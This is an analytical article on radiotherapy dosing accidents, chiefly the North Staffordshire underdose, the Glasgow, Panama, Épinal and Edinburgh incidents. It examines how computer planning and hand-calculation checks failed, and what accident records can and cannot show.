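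In April 1994 a report by an independent review body recommended a review of working practices in radiotherapy departments throughout Britain (BBC Ceefax, *Call for radiotherapy review in UK*, 1994). Fisher thought the recommendation too weak and wanted reviews to be compulsory. A review of working practices was at least more relevant than a search for similar equipment, since the mistake lay in a working practice.

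### How many patients, and what harm?

The number of patients varies between sources. Fisher's motion listed 447 living and 500 dead, a total of 947. The Independent gave 989 in September 1992. Ash and Bates reviewed 1,045 cases, and both the IAEA and Public Health England use that figure. It is the most reliable because it comes from doctors who reviewed each case, and earlier counts were probably incomplete. The definition of an affected patient may also have widened. The Independent wrote that the error affected only isocentric patients, while the IAEA also includes patients treated at non-standard distances, who could account for the difference of 56 between 989 and 1,045.

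Two other figures look like mistakes. A later report on compensation, The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder*, gives 1,075 patients, probably a slip for 1,045. Of two Ceefax pages from the same evening in April 1994, one gave almost 1,000 patients and the other about 500. The lower number may have come from the group for whom Ash and Bates thought harm was possible.

Ash and Bates announced their conclusions in September 1993 and published the review in *Clinical Oncology* in 1994 as *Report on the clinical effects of inadvertent radiation underdosage in 1045 patients*. They looked at each of the 1,045 cases and judged that an "adverse effect was possible" in 492, according to the Roanoke Times. That figure is the most widely repeated result of the case. Of the 492 patients, 401 had died, and the other 91 were alive but their cancer had returned.

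The IAEA describes the same 492 as patients with local recurrences "that could be attributed to the error". A local recurrence is the return of a cancer in the treated area, where too low a dose lets cancer cells survive. The low dose is much less likely to have harmed patients whose tumour stayed under control there, or who died of a cancer that had already spread elsewhere. This could explain how the reviewers narrowed 1,045 cases to 492.

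Ash and Bates do seem to have excluded many deaths. The Independent reported that 598 of the underdosed patients had died by September 1992. A year later, the reviewers counted only 401 deaths among the patients they thought the low dose might have harmed. If both counts are right, there were at least 197 deaths in which the reviewers did not see the low dose as a possible contributor.

Radiotherapy at the full dose does not cure everyone, so some of the 492 tumours would have come back anyway, and "could be attributed" does not mean "was due to". As a made-up example, suppose that 40 in every 100 patients with a certain cancer have a local recurrence after the full dose, and 50 in 100 after the reduced dose. The error has then caused ten recurrences in every 100 patients. But a doctor reading the notes cannot tell which ten of the 50 they are, and can say only that the low dose could have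 caused any of them.

Therefore, 492 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how many recurrences the error had caused by 1993. The true number could be far lower, but it is unlikely to be zero, because some of these patients received a third less than their prescribed dose, and doctors expect a smaller dose to control fewer tumours. Cancer specialists told The Independent in 1992 that the mistake was extremely serious because tumours might regrow.

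To estimate the harm more closely, researchers would need to compare these patients with others who had the same cancers at the same stages and received the full dose. Harm would also depend on the size of the shortfall, which varied sevenfold. An Australian centre underdosed several hundred patients by up to 5% between 2004 and 2006, and *News and Events* reports that an independent panel there concluded the vast majority would suffer no effect, though a small number in three tumour groups might have been affected. Patients with the smallest shortfalls at North Staffordshire probably had similar prospects, but the panel's conclusion can't be applied to those who missed 20 or 30% of their dose.

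Ash and Bates wrote that it was "impossible to be sure" how many patients had died because of the low doses and how many would have died anyway, and they attributed no particular number of deaths to the error. The Associated Press report opened by saying that the error may have contributed to "dozens" of deaths, but the figures later in the report neither support nor rule out that number. In April 1994 Ceefax reported that nobody had yet established whether anyone had died as a result. The larger totals in circulation, 500 and 598, count everyone in the underdosed group who had died. Many of them had serious cancers, and some deaths over nine years were certain whatever dose they received.

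The same uncertainty affected the claims for compensation, as the hospital admitted the fault but disputed that it had caused harm. After five years, lawyers for 95 patients and relatives agreed a settlement of £2 million plus costs. Individual payments varied, averaging about £21,000. The Independent's report of the settlement probably dates from about 1997, some years after the accident became public.

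English courts normally require a claimant to show that a mistake more likely than not caused the injury. In the made-up example above, only one recurrence in five is due to the low dose, so no single patient could show this, even though the hospital had harmed ten people. That gives claimants a good reason to settle, and a hospital with an admitted fault and nearly a hundred claims against it also has reasons to settle. The payment is therefore poor evidence of whether the error injured many patients or few.

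### Why the error lasted nine years

Too much radiation can injure healthy tissue within weeks, and staff may see the damage on the skin. Too little produces no such sign, and the patient may even find the treatment more comfortable than expected. The only consequence is that a tumour comes back months or years later, which doctors also see after correct treatment. The IAEA recommends auditing treatment results for this reason.

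Other hospitals have also been slow to notice low doses. At the Ottawa Hospital Cancer Centre, staff used wrong output tables for one machine for three years, from 2004 to 2007, according to another item in *News and Events*. As a result, 620 patients were underdosed, by up to 17% among those whom doctors hoped to cure. The Australian error lasted two years.

The North Staffordshire patients were also few and spread over nine years. About 116 a year received the wrong dose, or a little over two a week. Isocentric treatments made up only 6% of the department's work in that period. If almost all of the 1,045 affected patients were in that 6%, the department must have treated about 17,000 patients in total, or roughly 1,900 a year. Even a large rise in recurrences among the affected patients would hardly have changed the department's overall results. To detect it, someone would have had to group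 patients by treatment technique and compare each group's recurrence rate with the rate expected for its mix of cancers.

Testing the computer more thoroughly would not necessarily have helped. The system would probably have passed the usual comparison of dose maps, because it handled distance correctly. The fault lay in what staff did next, so only a test of the whole procedure could have found it. A physicist could have placed a dose meter 10 cm deep in a tank of water, asked for a plan giving 200 cGy at that point with an isocentric beam, let the radiographers work out the setting in their normal way, and run the machine. By the simplified formula, the meter would have read 162 cGy. The same test with the water surface at 100 cm would have given the correct dose and missed the error, because the extra correction has no effect at that distance.

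The test would have taken perhaps an afternoon. The hospital had about a year between buying the system and using it on patients, but the IAEA does not describe what the preliminary testing covered. Staff may not have thought to test isocentric treatment separately, since it had been so rare.

Any checks that staff made on individual patients also failed. The IAEA's call for procedures to check treatment times independently implies that the hospital's were missing or inadequate. A second radiographer who repeated the usual steps would have made the same correction, since the department had approved it. But in the example of the tumour 10 cm deep, a full hand calculation from the prescription gives about 472 monitor units, and the 382 that staff would have set differs from that by more than any reasonable tolerance.

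The staff also could not easily have recognised the error from experience, because they had planned very few isocentric treatments by hand. Staff who had planned hundreds might have noticed that the new settings were low. Once the computer came into use, they saw the wrong settings week after week, and after a year or two a correct setting would have looked odd.

Measuring the dose on the patient could also have caught the error, provided that staff had calculated the expected reading from the prescription and not from the monitor units. The Chief Medical Officer recommended such measurements in his report for 2006 and added that British hospitals still did not commonly make them. As an alternative, he suggested a dummy run, in which staff deliver and measure the first dose with no patient present. He also complained that hospitals often discovered errors by chance. North Staffordshire's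 discovery fits that description, since the hospital did not buy its new computer system to check the old procedure. Without the purchase, the error might have continued well past 1991.

Outside oversight did not catch the error either. *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (1992), in the *British Medical Journal*, recalled that the 1988 cobalt accident at Exeter, which overdosed 207 patients, made many radiotherapists wonder whether a systematic underdose might also be going on somewhere. One had been going on in Stoke-on-Trent for six years. But the government responded to Exeter by promising further guidance on calibrating treatment machines, in a written answer in Hansard (1988). Calibration tests only the machine's output, so the North Staffordshire machine could have passed every week while staff set too few monitor units.

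The Department of Health's inspectors were concentrating on incidents that hospitals had already reported, according to an early March answer in Hansard (1992). Those reports could not include errors that the hospitals hadn't noticed.

### Two ways to read the accident

One reading of the case is that computerisation removed a check. Before 1982, the people who set the machine calculated the whole dose themselves, so they knew what the final number included. Afterwards, they received a figure from a program whose workings they could not see, and they did too little of the calculation to notice when their part did not fit the program's. A single full hand calculation for an isocentric patient in late 1982 would have exposed the error.

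This reading has support. The IAEA lists independent checking of individual calculations among its lessons, and the error was large enough for a hand calculation to catch easily. A second, separate calculation also finally exposed the mistake, although a new computer, not a person, did the calculation.

The other reading is that the harm came from a hand calculation that staff kept doing after it was no longer needed. If the department had set the machine from the planning system's figures without further correction, the distance error would not have happened. On this view the hospital had automated too little of the work, or had automated it without deciding which manual steps to stop. That decision was harder because the old correction was not written down. A written procedure would have stated what the correction was for and which tables it went with, and someone introducing the computer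 could have gone through it line by line.

The computer also does not seem to have removed a check. The IAEA's account describes hand calculation at the hospital before 1982 as the way staff obtained the dose, and does not mention anyone repeating it. The department had done too few isocentric treatments to have much of a routine for them. The computer made these treatments practical, and the hospital then did far more of them without introducing any safeguard.

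The radiographers and the physicist misunderstood the computer's output. Deskilling explains little of the error, because the radiographers kept making distance corrections by hand throughout the nine years and, as far as the accounts show, made them accurately. Long practice with hand calculation may even have contributed, since they had learned from it that skin at 90 cm always needed a correction.

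Automation bias explains the error no better, because the North Staffordshire staff changed a figure they should have accepted. They did so because they misunderstood what it represented, and nothing suggests they distrusted the machine.

The leftover manual step explanation depends on staff having made the correction by hand. If The Independent was right that someone had programmed it into the computer, the mistake was in setting up the system, and staff might have used its output unchanged. A hand check would then look more valuable, because it would have been the only calculation done outside the computer. But the programmed factor would still have been a copy of the old manual correction, and the hospital would still have done hardly any isocentric work before, so there was little earlier checking of such work to lose.

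The surviving manual correction explains how the doses came to be wrong, and the lack of an independent calculation explains why the error persisted. The evidence supports the view that a check was missing, but there is much weaker evidence that an earlier check had been lost.

According to press reports and later official summaries, the inquiries found that staff corrected for distance twice, that this practice began with a human decision in 1982, and that the hospital lacked proper procedures for accepting a new planning system. They put the number of patients affected at 1,045 but did not settle the number of deaths. They also did not establish whether a second person recalculated doses before the computer arrived. If someone did, and the practice ended in 1982, the hospital gave up a check on the great majority of its patients, who were treated at 100 cm and were not affected by this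 error.

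## Did other accidents follow the same pattern?

At North Staffordshire, staff repeated a correction that the planning system had already made, and for nine years nobody did the separate calculation that would have exposed it. Other hospitals have had accidents with one or both of these features. The IAEA collected many of them in *Lessons Learned from Accidental Exposures in Radiotherapy* (2000), number 17 in its Safety Reports Series, and gave each accident an event number. Later accidents in Panama, Glasgow and the French town of Épinal show other ways a wrong figure from a computer can end up being used in a patient's treatment.

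### Corrections made twice

In Events 23 and 31 of the IAEA's collection, staff applied the wedge factor by hand although the computer had already done so. Planners divide by this factor, so applying it twice raises the monitor units and gives the patient too much radiation, whereas the extra correction at North Staffordshire gave patients too little. The size of the error depends only on the wedge. The second correction doubles the dose if the wedge lets half the radiation through, and raises it by 25% if the wedge lets 80% through.

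The same mistake does no harm in a beam without a wedge, because the wedge factor is then 1. Similarly, the extra distance correction at North Staffordshire did no harm at 100 cm. A department could test its procedure on an open beam, get the correct answer, and still miscalculate for every patient who needed a wedge.

A hand calculation exposed the error in Event 23. Whoever did it presumably started from the prescription and included the wedge once.

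### Glasgow

At the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow, staff applied the same scaling twice. The centre treated a few patients a year with radiation to the whole brain and spinal cord. According to the IAEA's training slides, *Prevention of Accidental Exposure in Radiotherapy*, the centre calculated these plans for a dose of 1 Gy (100 cGy). Radiographers then scaled up the monitor units to match the dose prescribed for each fraction.

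Suppose a beam needs 100 monitor units to deliver 100 cGy, and the patient is to receive 175 cGy per fraction. The printout shows the 100 monitor units needed for 100 cGy, and the radiographer multiplies by 1.75 and sets 175. If the printout already shows 175 and the radiographer multiplies again, the machine delivers 306 monitor units and the patient receives a dose 75% too high.

The centre created the conditions for this mistake in May 2005, when it upgraded its software to Varis 7. *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?* (Epstein, 2010), a commentary that quotes the official report, describes the change. Before the upgrade, planners always had the planning module print monitor units per 100 cGy. Afterwards, the centre linked this module more closely to the rest of the software, and planners were supposed to enter the prescribed dose. The printout then gave monitor units for that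 dose.

The reason for the change was sensible, since electronic transfer avoids copying figures by hand from one system to another, which carries a high risk of error. But the centre had decided to keep transferring whole-nervous-system plans by hand, using a paper form that still called for monitor units per 100 cGy. Staff now had to convert the printed figure back to the old scale before writing it on the form. If they forgot, the later scaling step repeated what the computer had already done.

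The centre planned five such treatments between the upgrade and the discovery of the error:

| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | The planner did not enter the prescribed dose as the new procedure required, and the treatment was safe |
| November 2005 | The prescription was 100 cGy per fraction, so the old and new scales gave the same number |
| December 2005 | The planner did not convert the figure, the checks missed it, and the patient received an overdose |
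| January 2006 | A senior planner noticed that the printout was for 175 cGy and the form was not, and converted the figure |
| February 2006 | The planner again did not convert the figure, but a colleague found the mistake |

The February discovery was largely due to luck. A radiographer asked why the printout was marked "Rejected", a status Epstein thinks staff used to stop the software from transferring the plan automatically. A senior planner looked at the plan again to answer the question and saw that the monitor units were wrong.

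The December plan was for Lisa Norris, who had a brain tumour and was treated in January 2006. Epstein describes her dose as almost twice what her doctors intended. The figure more often quoted is 58% above the prescription, which fits a repeated scaling step better, since that step would double the dose only if the fraction were about 200 cGy. She suffered serious radiation burns, according to Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*, and died in October 2006, aged 16. Epstein's commentary treats her death as a consequence of the accident, but the Scottish Government attributes it to the tumour.

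The official inquiry named "a single erroneous entry" on the planning paperwork as the principal cause, and Reuters reported that senior staff had also missed it in their checks. *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (Johnson, 2006), the report of that inquiry, identified an inexperienced member of staff, gaps in supervision and ineffective double-checking as contributing factors. Training and written procedures had also not been kept up to date with the changes to the software.

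Inexperience may also have helped to catch the error. The senior planner who noticed the mismatch in January had never planned a whole-nervous-system treatment and did not know that the procedure had changed. Epstein suggests that the planner therefore read the form and the printout carefully instead of following a habit. The idea is hard to test with only one such case.

Glasgow is the closest parallel to North Staffordshire. A manual step had been correct for years, a change in the computer's output made it wrong, and staff kept doing it for a rare type of treatment. Calculating the monitor units from the prescription, without using the printout, would have revealed a difference far above any normal tolerance, but a checker who only compared the form with the printout would have found no discrepancy.

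Epstein recommends a rehearsal, arguing that practice plans made before the new arrangement went into use would have shown planners forgetting the conversion. That is probably right if the practice plans resembled real ones. A rehearsal with a prescription of 100 cGy would have gone smoothly, as the November plan did.

### Wrong data in the computer

Some accidents happened without anyone misunderstanding the computer's output. In Event 24, the planning system held wrong data for the treatment machine, and patients received overdoses of 15%. Nobody compared its results with a manual calculation. The error was about six times Edinburgh's 2.5% tolerance, so a manual check would have exposed it if the checker had used tables from separate measurements.

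In Event 30, a technologist preparing for an examination reworked the calculations in old patient files by hand for practice. The answers did not match the treatments patients had received, and 12 of those treatments turned out to be wrong.

This is good evidence that hand calculation could find errors that a department's normal routine had missed. It also shows that the ability is of little use unless someone applies it before patients are treated. The technologist was able, or nearly able, to do the calculations, but the department could treat patients without them. Staff had already delivered all 12 treatments by the time the exercise revealed the errors.

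### Panama

The National Oncology Institute in Panama gave radiotherapy to about 1,100 patients in 2000, using one cobalt machine for external beams. The machine ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes the accident there in unusual detail.

The institute's doctors protected healthy tissue by placing shielding blocks in the beam. Physicists traced the outline of each block on a digitising tablet so that the planning system could account for it. The program could draw dose maps for beams with no more than four blocks, but one oncologist wanted maps for beams with five.

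At first the physicists left the fifth and smallest block out of the computer plan but still placed it in the beam. Tissue under a block scatters less radiation towards the tumour. The program did not account for this reduction under the fifth block, so it slightly overestimated the dose, and patients received a few per cent less than prescribed. The physicists understood this error and accepted it as a temporary compromise.

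In August 2000 they tried what seemed a better solution, tracing all the blocks together as if they were one, with one continuous loop around the inner edges and a second around the outer edges. The program accepted the outline. It calculated an essentially correct treatment time if the loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the correct time if they ran in the same direction. The program's diagram looked the same as for blocks entered correctly, and it displayed no warning.

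Consultants from the M. D. Anderson hospital in Houston reproduced the fault in April 2001 but could not fully explain it. They suspected that the program left scattered radiation out of its calculation when physicists entered the blocks in this way. The program would then underestimate the dose delivered each minute and set too long a treatment time.

The direction of tracing may have mattered because many programs count the area inside a clockwise loop as positive and the area inside an anticlockwise loop as negative. If the outer loop encloses 200 square centimetres and the inner loop 120, tracing them in opposite directions gives 200 − 120 = 80, the true area of the shielding. Tracing them in the same direction gives 200 + 120 = 320, more than the whole area inside the outer loop. A program that used this larger figure would remove far too much scattered radiation from its calculation.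 This is a guess about the Panama software, but it fits both the consultants' suspicion and the effect of direction.

The new method was also quicker than tracing the blocks one at a time, so the physicists began using it routinely for pelvic treatments, even when there were only four blocks. The institute used it for 28 patients with prostate or cervical cancer between August 2000 and March 2001.

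By the time the IAEA team arrived in late May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died. The team judged that radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths, attributed one to cancer, and could not determine the cause of the other two. Most of the 20 survivors had bowel injuries. The doctors expected about three-quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications, some possibly fatal.

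### What a hand calculation would have shown in Panama

A hand calculation did not require any knowledge of how the program handled loops. The usual formula applies, with the cobalt machine's dose rate in place of the output per monitor unit. As an illustration, suppose that one of four beams should give 50 cGy at a depth of 10 cm, the machine delivers 100 cGy a minute near the surface, the depth dose is 55%, and the tray that holds the blocks lets 97% of the radiation through:

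time = 50 ÷ (100 × 0.55 × 0.97) = 0.94 minutes

The planning system would have given nearly 1.9 minutes. A simple calculation that ignored the blocks would have been off by a few per cent, as it was when the physicists left out the fifth block, but that is small compared with an error of 100%.

In April 2001, the Pan American Health Organization calculated these patients' doses by hand and confirmed the overexposure. Two years earlier, when staff were still entering blocks one at a time, visiting auditors had checked a random selection of the institute's treatment times by hand and found that the planning system's times were within 1% of their own. A hand check would therefore have been reliable enough to reveal a doubled treatment time immediately.

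The staff could probably have done the calculation themselves. The 1999 auditors noted that the institute's physicists had compared the planning system with manual calculations for some typical treatments when they accepted it, but had kept no records. Until December 2000, the institute also used printed tables to work out treatment times for radioactive sources placed inside the body. However, it had no rule requiring a second calculation for each external treatment.

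One test of the new method before the first patient might have revealed the error, but it could also have missed it, because the physicists had not written the method down and they traced the loops in different directions for different patients. If the test had used loops in opposite directions, the result would have been correct and the method would have seemed safe. For this reason, recalculating each patient's treatment was better protection than testing the procedure once. The same was true of the Pinnacle fault in Houston, which appeared only when the beams came in a certain order.

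### Why reviewing the charts did not help

The institute did double-check treatment times. One physicist copied the time from the computer printout into the patient's chart, and a second checked and signed it. This procedure could catch a copying error, but not an error in the printed time itself.

In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had diarrhoea for much longer than usual, and asked the physicists to review those patients' treatment plans. The physicists checked the charts and found nothing unusual. More patients developed the same symptoms in December. The physicists began looking for a cause in February 2001 and identified the fault in March. According to the IAEA, the physicists had not checked the computer's dose maps and treatment times in the earlier reviews because they implicitly assumed that its calculations were correct.

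Automation bias fits Panama better than it fits the other accidents described here. Patients were showing signs of too much radiation, and the people looking for the cause checked everything except the treatment time, which determined the dose. A more ordinary explanation is that the physicists had a fixed procedure for reviewing charts, which had never included recalculating the time, and they simply repeated it when the doctors asked for a review. The two explanations are hard to separate, because staff may have left recalculation out of the procedure on the grounds that they trusted the computer.

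The technologists who ran the machine set similar times for similar patients every day, so a doubled treatment time could also have looked odd to them. At this institute, however, they took no part in calculating doses. The investigators recommended closer teamwork and better awareness of each patient, and warned hospitals not to let a heavy workload lower their standards.

Outside checks missed the error for a different reason. Auditors visited in February 2001, when patients were already being harmed, and tested the planning system on an open beam, a beam with a wedge and a beam with one block. The measured doses agreed with the prescribed ones to within 2.1%. Nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering blocks, and no written procedure described it. The institute also took part in an international scheme in which hospitals irradiate small detectors and post them back for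 measurement. Its results in August 2000 were satisfactory, but the scheme tested the machine's calibration, which was not at fault.

The physicists were using the program in a way its makers had not intended, but they were not solely responsible for the result. The investigators criticised the unclear instructions and the program's failure to reject or flag an outline it could not handle. They recommended that manufacturers build in such warnings and that hospitals verify treatment times by manual calculation. Manual checks are needed alongside the warnings because manufacturers cannot predict every workaround that hospitals might use.

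### A check that no longer fitted the treatment

The hospital in the Panama accident had no routine hand check to lose. The accident at Épinal in 2004 and 2005 is the most often cited example of a hospital giving up a check it had been using.

The hospital at Épinal had replaced metal wedges with computer-controlled ones. With a computer-controlled wedge, one of the jaws that shape the beam moves across while the beam is on, so that one side of the treated area receives more radiation than the other. The dose pattern resembles that of a metal wedge, but fewer monitor units are needed because no metal absorbs part of the beam. If a planner calculates for a metal wedge and the machine uses a computer-controlled one, the patient receives an overdose, as happened to men with prostate cancer at the hospital.

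By the usual account, the hospital's existing independent check of monitor units did not work with the new wedges, and staff treated patients without replacing it. A check based on the wedge factors for metal filters would have needed new measurements and a new table. Without them, it would have disagreed with the planning system for every patient, even when the plan was correct. Staff would then have had good reason to stop using it, but much less reason to start treating patients before a replacement was ready.

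In 2009, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) published *ICRP publication 112*, its guidance on preventing accidents with newer radiotherapy technology. Where conventional checks do not work for a new technique, it advises hospitals to maintain the same level of safety by designing new tests or by modifying and validating the old ones.

If the usual account is right, Épinal supports the idea of a lost safeguard more directly than North Staffordshire does, because the hospital had a working check and stopped using it. It does not show that anyone had forgotten how to do the calculation. The old method no longer gave the right answer, and even a physicist with decades of practice could not have corrected it without new data.

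### Four kinds of failure

| What went wrong | Accidents | What a hand calculation from the prescription could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Staff repeated a correction that the computer had made | North Staffordshire, Glasgow, Events 23 and 31 | Exposed the error, if the checker did not start from the computer's figure |
| Staff trusted wrong data in the planning system | Event 24 | Exposed the error, if the checker's tables came from separate measurements |
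| Staff used the program in a way its makers had not intended | Panama | Exposed the error easily, even with a rough calculation |
| The existing check did not work for a new technique | Épinal | Very little, until physicists had measured data for the new technique |

The accidents had different causes, and only those in the top row repeat what happened at North Staffordshire. In those cases people did too much by hand after the computer arrived, and accepting the computer's figure would have prevented the harm, whereas in Panama and Event 24 accepting it caused the harm. A department that learned from only one of these groups to trust computers more, or less, would have made the other kind of accident more likely.

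The accidents are more alike in how they began. Except in Event 24, staff had changed how they worked or were combining their own calculations with a computer's. At North Staffordshire and in Panama, nobody had written down the procedure that mattered, and at Glasgow the documents had not been updated to match the software. The affected treatments were also a small part of each department's work. Glasgow planned about five of them a year. In Panama, if the institute kept treating patients at the same rate as in the year 2000, the 28 patients were about 4% of those treated in the seven months or so that the method was in use. Staff therefore had few chances to notice that something was wrong, and each department's other results looked normal.

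### Accidents caused by hand calculation

Hand calculation has caused accidents too. In Events 28 and 36 of the IAEA's collection, the error was in the manual calculation. In Edinburgh in 2015, two radiographers working by hand both arrived at the same dose, which was twice the correct one.

Errors made by hand often affect only one patient, because the next patient's calculation starts afresh, while a fault in a computer or a standard procedure affects everyone whose treatment involves it. There are exceptions. In the Exeter accident of 1988, a mistake in a human calculation affected 207 patients because every later treatment time depended on the figure for the cobalt source's output.

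A collection of accidents can't show whether patients were safer when staff calculated everything by hand, because it leaves out the treatments that went well. Suppose a collection contains 20 accidents from computer planning and five from hand calculation. If computers planned ten times as many treatments, computer planning had the lower accident rate, despite accounting for four times as many accidents.

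Major radiotherapy accidents are rare. UK staff deliver tens of thousands of radiotherapy exposures accurately and safely every day, according to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), and *Accident prevention in radiotherapy* describes only nine major accidents from around the world. With so few cases, discovering one more could noticeably change the balance between causes.

Collections of accidents are also a poor guide to how well checks work. Every patient in them received the wrong dose, so the hospital's checks must have failed, come too late or been missing. Because every accident lacks an effective check by definition, finding this repeatedly doesn't show how many errors such checks normally stop. When a hand calculation catches a doubled treatment time before the first fraction, staff correct the plan and the patient never appears in a list of accidents.

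This can even make good checks look useless. Imagine 100 hospitals that each make ten serious planning errors. In 95 of them, an independent check catches nine of the ten errors, and the other five hospitals have no check. The 95 hospitals have 95 accidents in total, and the five have 50. Someone reading the accident reports would see that about two-thirds of the accidents happened despite an independent check, although the check prevented 90% of the accidents in each hospital that used it.

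Which accidents come to light also depends on the kind of error. The overdoses in Panama caused symptoms within months, while the underdoses at North Staffordshire went unnoticed for nine years. A collection of known accidents will therefore probably contain too few underdoses, and too few errors from hospitals where nobody ever did a second calculation. The 12 wrong treatments in Event 30 entered the IAEA's list only because a technologist had an examination to pass. Even Britain's national reporting system depends on staff noticing an error and choosing to report it, because reporting is voluntary.

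Epstein tried to calculate a failure rate for Glasgow, where the number of treatments is roughly known. He assumed 12 whole-nervous-system plans without an error before the upgrade, and counted four failures in the five plans after it. Starting from no prior knowledge of the failure rate, he put the chance of failure at a little over 25% per plan. The standard formula for this calculation adds one to the failures and two to the plans, which gives (4 + 1) ÷ (17 + 2), or 26%.

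That figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure and which plans are included. Two of Epstein's four failures, in August and November 2005, did not produce a wrong dose, and leaving them out lowers the estimate to 16%. The 12 earlier plans used the old procedure, in which planners had no conversion to forget, which is a good reason to exclude those plans instead. Counting all four failures but only the five later plans raises the estimate to 71%.

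## Have staff lost the skill to calculate by hand?

A correct hand calculation would have exposed most of the errors described so far. At the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in September 2015, however, two radiographers separately got the hand calculation wrong, and a patient received 40 Gy instead of 20 Gy. Secondary calculation software gave the correct answer before treatment began, but the staff did not believe it. Scottish Government investigators interviewed the people involved and reported how often the staff had done this calculation before and what they thought of the software.

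### Two matching wrong answers

The patient had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and pain from a collapsed vertebra in the neck. Staff often treat this area with one beam from behind, but the oncologist was concerned that this would damage the mouth as the beam left the body. The oncologist instead prescribed a beam from each side, with the skin 100 cm from the source for each beam.

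Each fraction was meant to give the middle of the neck 400 cGy, half from each side. The centre's written method required doubling the depth dose, but the first radiographer forgot to do this and divided by 82.6% instead of 165.2%. The remaining steps were correct, but the result was 493 monitor units per beam for each fraction instead of about 246.

The second radiographer sat at another desk in the same room, used similar tables and the same method, and left out the same step. The two did not discuss the calculation until both had finished. Nobody can examine the second calculation now, because the radiographer did it on a loose sheet and threw it away, which was normal practice at the centre.

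The figure of 493 might not have looked strange. It is the correct setting for a single beam that delivers the whole 400 cGy at that depth, and the centre usually treated the neck with a single beam. Of 181 neck treatments between 2012 and 2015, 121 used one beam from behind and 53 used two side beams with the skin at 100 cm. The other seven were isocentric.

The patient received five fractions of 8 Gy instead of 4 Gy. The inspector considered the overdose more severe than the one at Glasgow, according to STV News' *Cancer patient given double the radiation dose required*.

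### How the checking program came to agree

A third radiographer correctly entered the treatment details and the figure of 493 into the centre's planning software and transferred them to RadCalc. This program calculates the monitor units from the prescription and compares them with the hand-calculated figure. RadCalc showed that the hand figure was 100% too high, outside the centre's 2.5% tolerance.

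The radiographers concluded that RadCalc was wrong. The centre had moved nearly all its treatments with two side beams to the isocentric technique, and only those for the neck and the whole brain still used a skin distance of 100 cm. The only explanation staff could give was "historical reasons". For these treatments, they had to adapt the plan after transferring it to RadCalc. The instructions, reproduced in the Scottish Government report, were to copy a calculation point, move the copy to the middle of the neck by changing a coordinate, reset the skin distance and type in the dose.

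Many radiographers thought RadCalc did not work well for such treatments. One told the investigators that it felt as if you had to "make the RadCalc fit the calculation". The manufacturer replied that the program suited these treatments, and that staff could have avoided most of the extra steps by marking the point in the planning system and importing it.

A fourth radiographer tried to resolve the discrepancy and could not, so a physicist took over. At some stage, someone changed the dose that each beam was supposed to contribute from 200 to 400 cGy. The investigators could not establish who did this or when. Monitor units rise in proportion to the dose, so the change doubled RadCalc's answer:

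| | Correct entries | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dose entered for each beam | 200 cGy | 400 cGy |
| Combined dose to the middle of the neck | 400 cGy | 800 cGy |
| RadCalc's monitor units per beam | 244 | 488 |
| Monitor units from the hand calculation | 493 | 493 |
| Apparent result | Hand figure about twice RadCalc's | Agreement within 1% |

The second column gives the figures that Scottish Government investigators found in the saved plan. The 244 is half of the saved 488.

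The change may have been an honest reading of the instructions, which required the user to enter "the prescribed dose per fraction" without specifying whether this meant the dose from one beam or from both. The centre had recently rewritten the instructions. The physicist began with an older method and then switched to the new version, but had not been trained in it.

RadCalc still showed signs that something was wrong. When the investigators repeated the change, it displayed an alert that the beams together exceeded the prescribed dose by 100%. The physicist told them that this alert sometimes came up in plans with several calculation points, so it hadn't seemed alarming. The alert also disappeared as soon as the user moved to another screen. A separate screen in the saved plan showed the dose at the calculation point as 200% of the prescription instead of the correct 100%.

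The staff trusted their own work over RadCalc's first answer, which was correct. Automation bias would have led them to accept that answer, and the patient would have received the right dose. They still wanted RadCalc's figure to match theirs, and they kept working on the program until it did. They then took the match as confirmation, although it came from entries that someone had altered.

Their distrust had some basis, because a check that is awkward to set up will produce false alarms, which people learn to discount. But the size of the discrepancy should have made staff suspect the hand calculation. Confusing the distance to the skin with the distance to the middle of the neck would change the answer by only about 11%. A factor of two, in a treatment with two beams, suggests that someone failed to divide the dose between them. The investigators made the same point, and recommended that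 staff recheck the prescription, the data entry and the hand calculation whenever the two figures differ for no obvious reason, regardless of which figure seems more believable.

### Were the radiographers out of practice?

The first radiographer estimated that they had planned about five neck treatments of this kind in the previous four years, and the second estimated between three and eight. The investigators were concerned that "learning that is not reinforced by regular practice can be forgotten", and concluded that infrequent use of the method had contributed to both mistakes. Both radiographers also thought the calculation was so simple that they did not look at the written procedure.

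Lack of practice is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it has gaps. The radiographers still knew how to calculate. They said they had done these plans successfully before, and this time they missed one step. In addition, the count of 53 treatments covers only the neck. If staff calculated whole-brain treatments by hand in the same way, they had practised doubling the percentage more often than the neck figures suggest.

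Practice may even have contributed to the mistake. Dividing by the plain percentage is correct for a single beam, and the centre planned more than twice as many neck treatments that way. A radiographer working from habit would tend not to double the percentage, and more single-beam calculations would strengthen that habit. The two needed practice at the less common calculation, or a method that made the extra step harder to miss. Both knew they could halve the dose first instead, and both said they would have been less likely to make the mistake if they had.

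The Edinburgh centre had brought back hand calculation about two years before the accident. Until autumn 2013, staff used two programs written at the centre, T and Check, as part of planning and checking. According to the Scottish Government report, the centre then became unsure whether T suited its new accelerators, and told radiographers to do both calculations from the tables. The radiographers could have lost practice while the programs were in use, but nobody compared their accuracy before and after the change.

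### Weak understanding of the software

The training records are more complete for hand calculation than for RadCalc. The centre required trainee radiographers to complete ten practice calculations for opposed beams, and the Scottish Government investigators found completed workbooks for three of the four radiographers. The fourth had qualified before the centre introduced the workbook. Trainees were also supposed to check at least 15 hand calculations with RadCalc, but there was no written record of any of the four doing a single check.

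A department with missing training records may still have trained its staff. Gaps in training records also seem to have been common in British departments. The UK Government's *Learning from the past 10 years of the Radiotherapy Clinical Site Visit* lists staff training and authorisation as a theme in 20 visit reports, one fewer than patient identification, the most frequent theme. The visitors mostly asked departments to improve their documents, and often found that the work was better than the paperwork.

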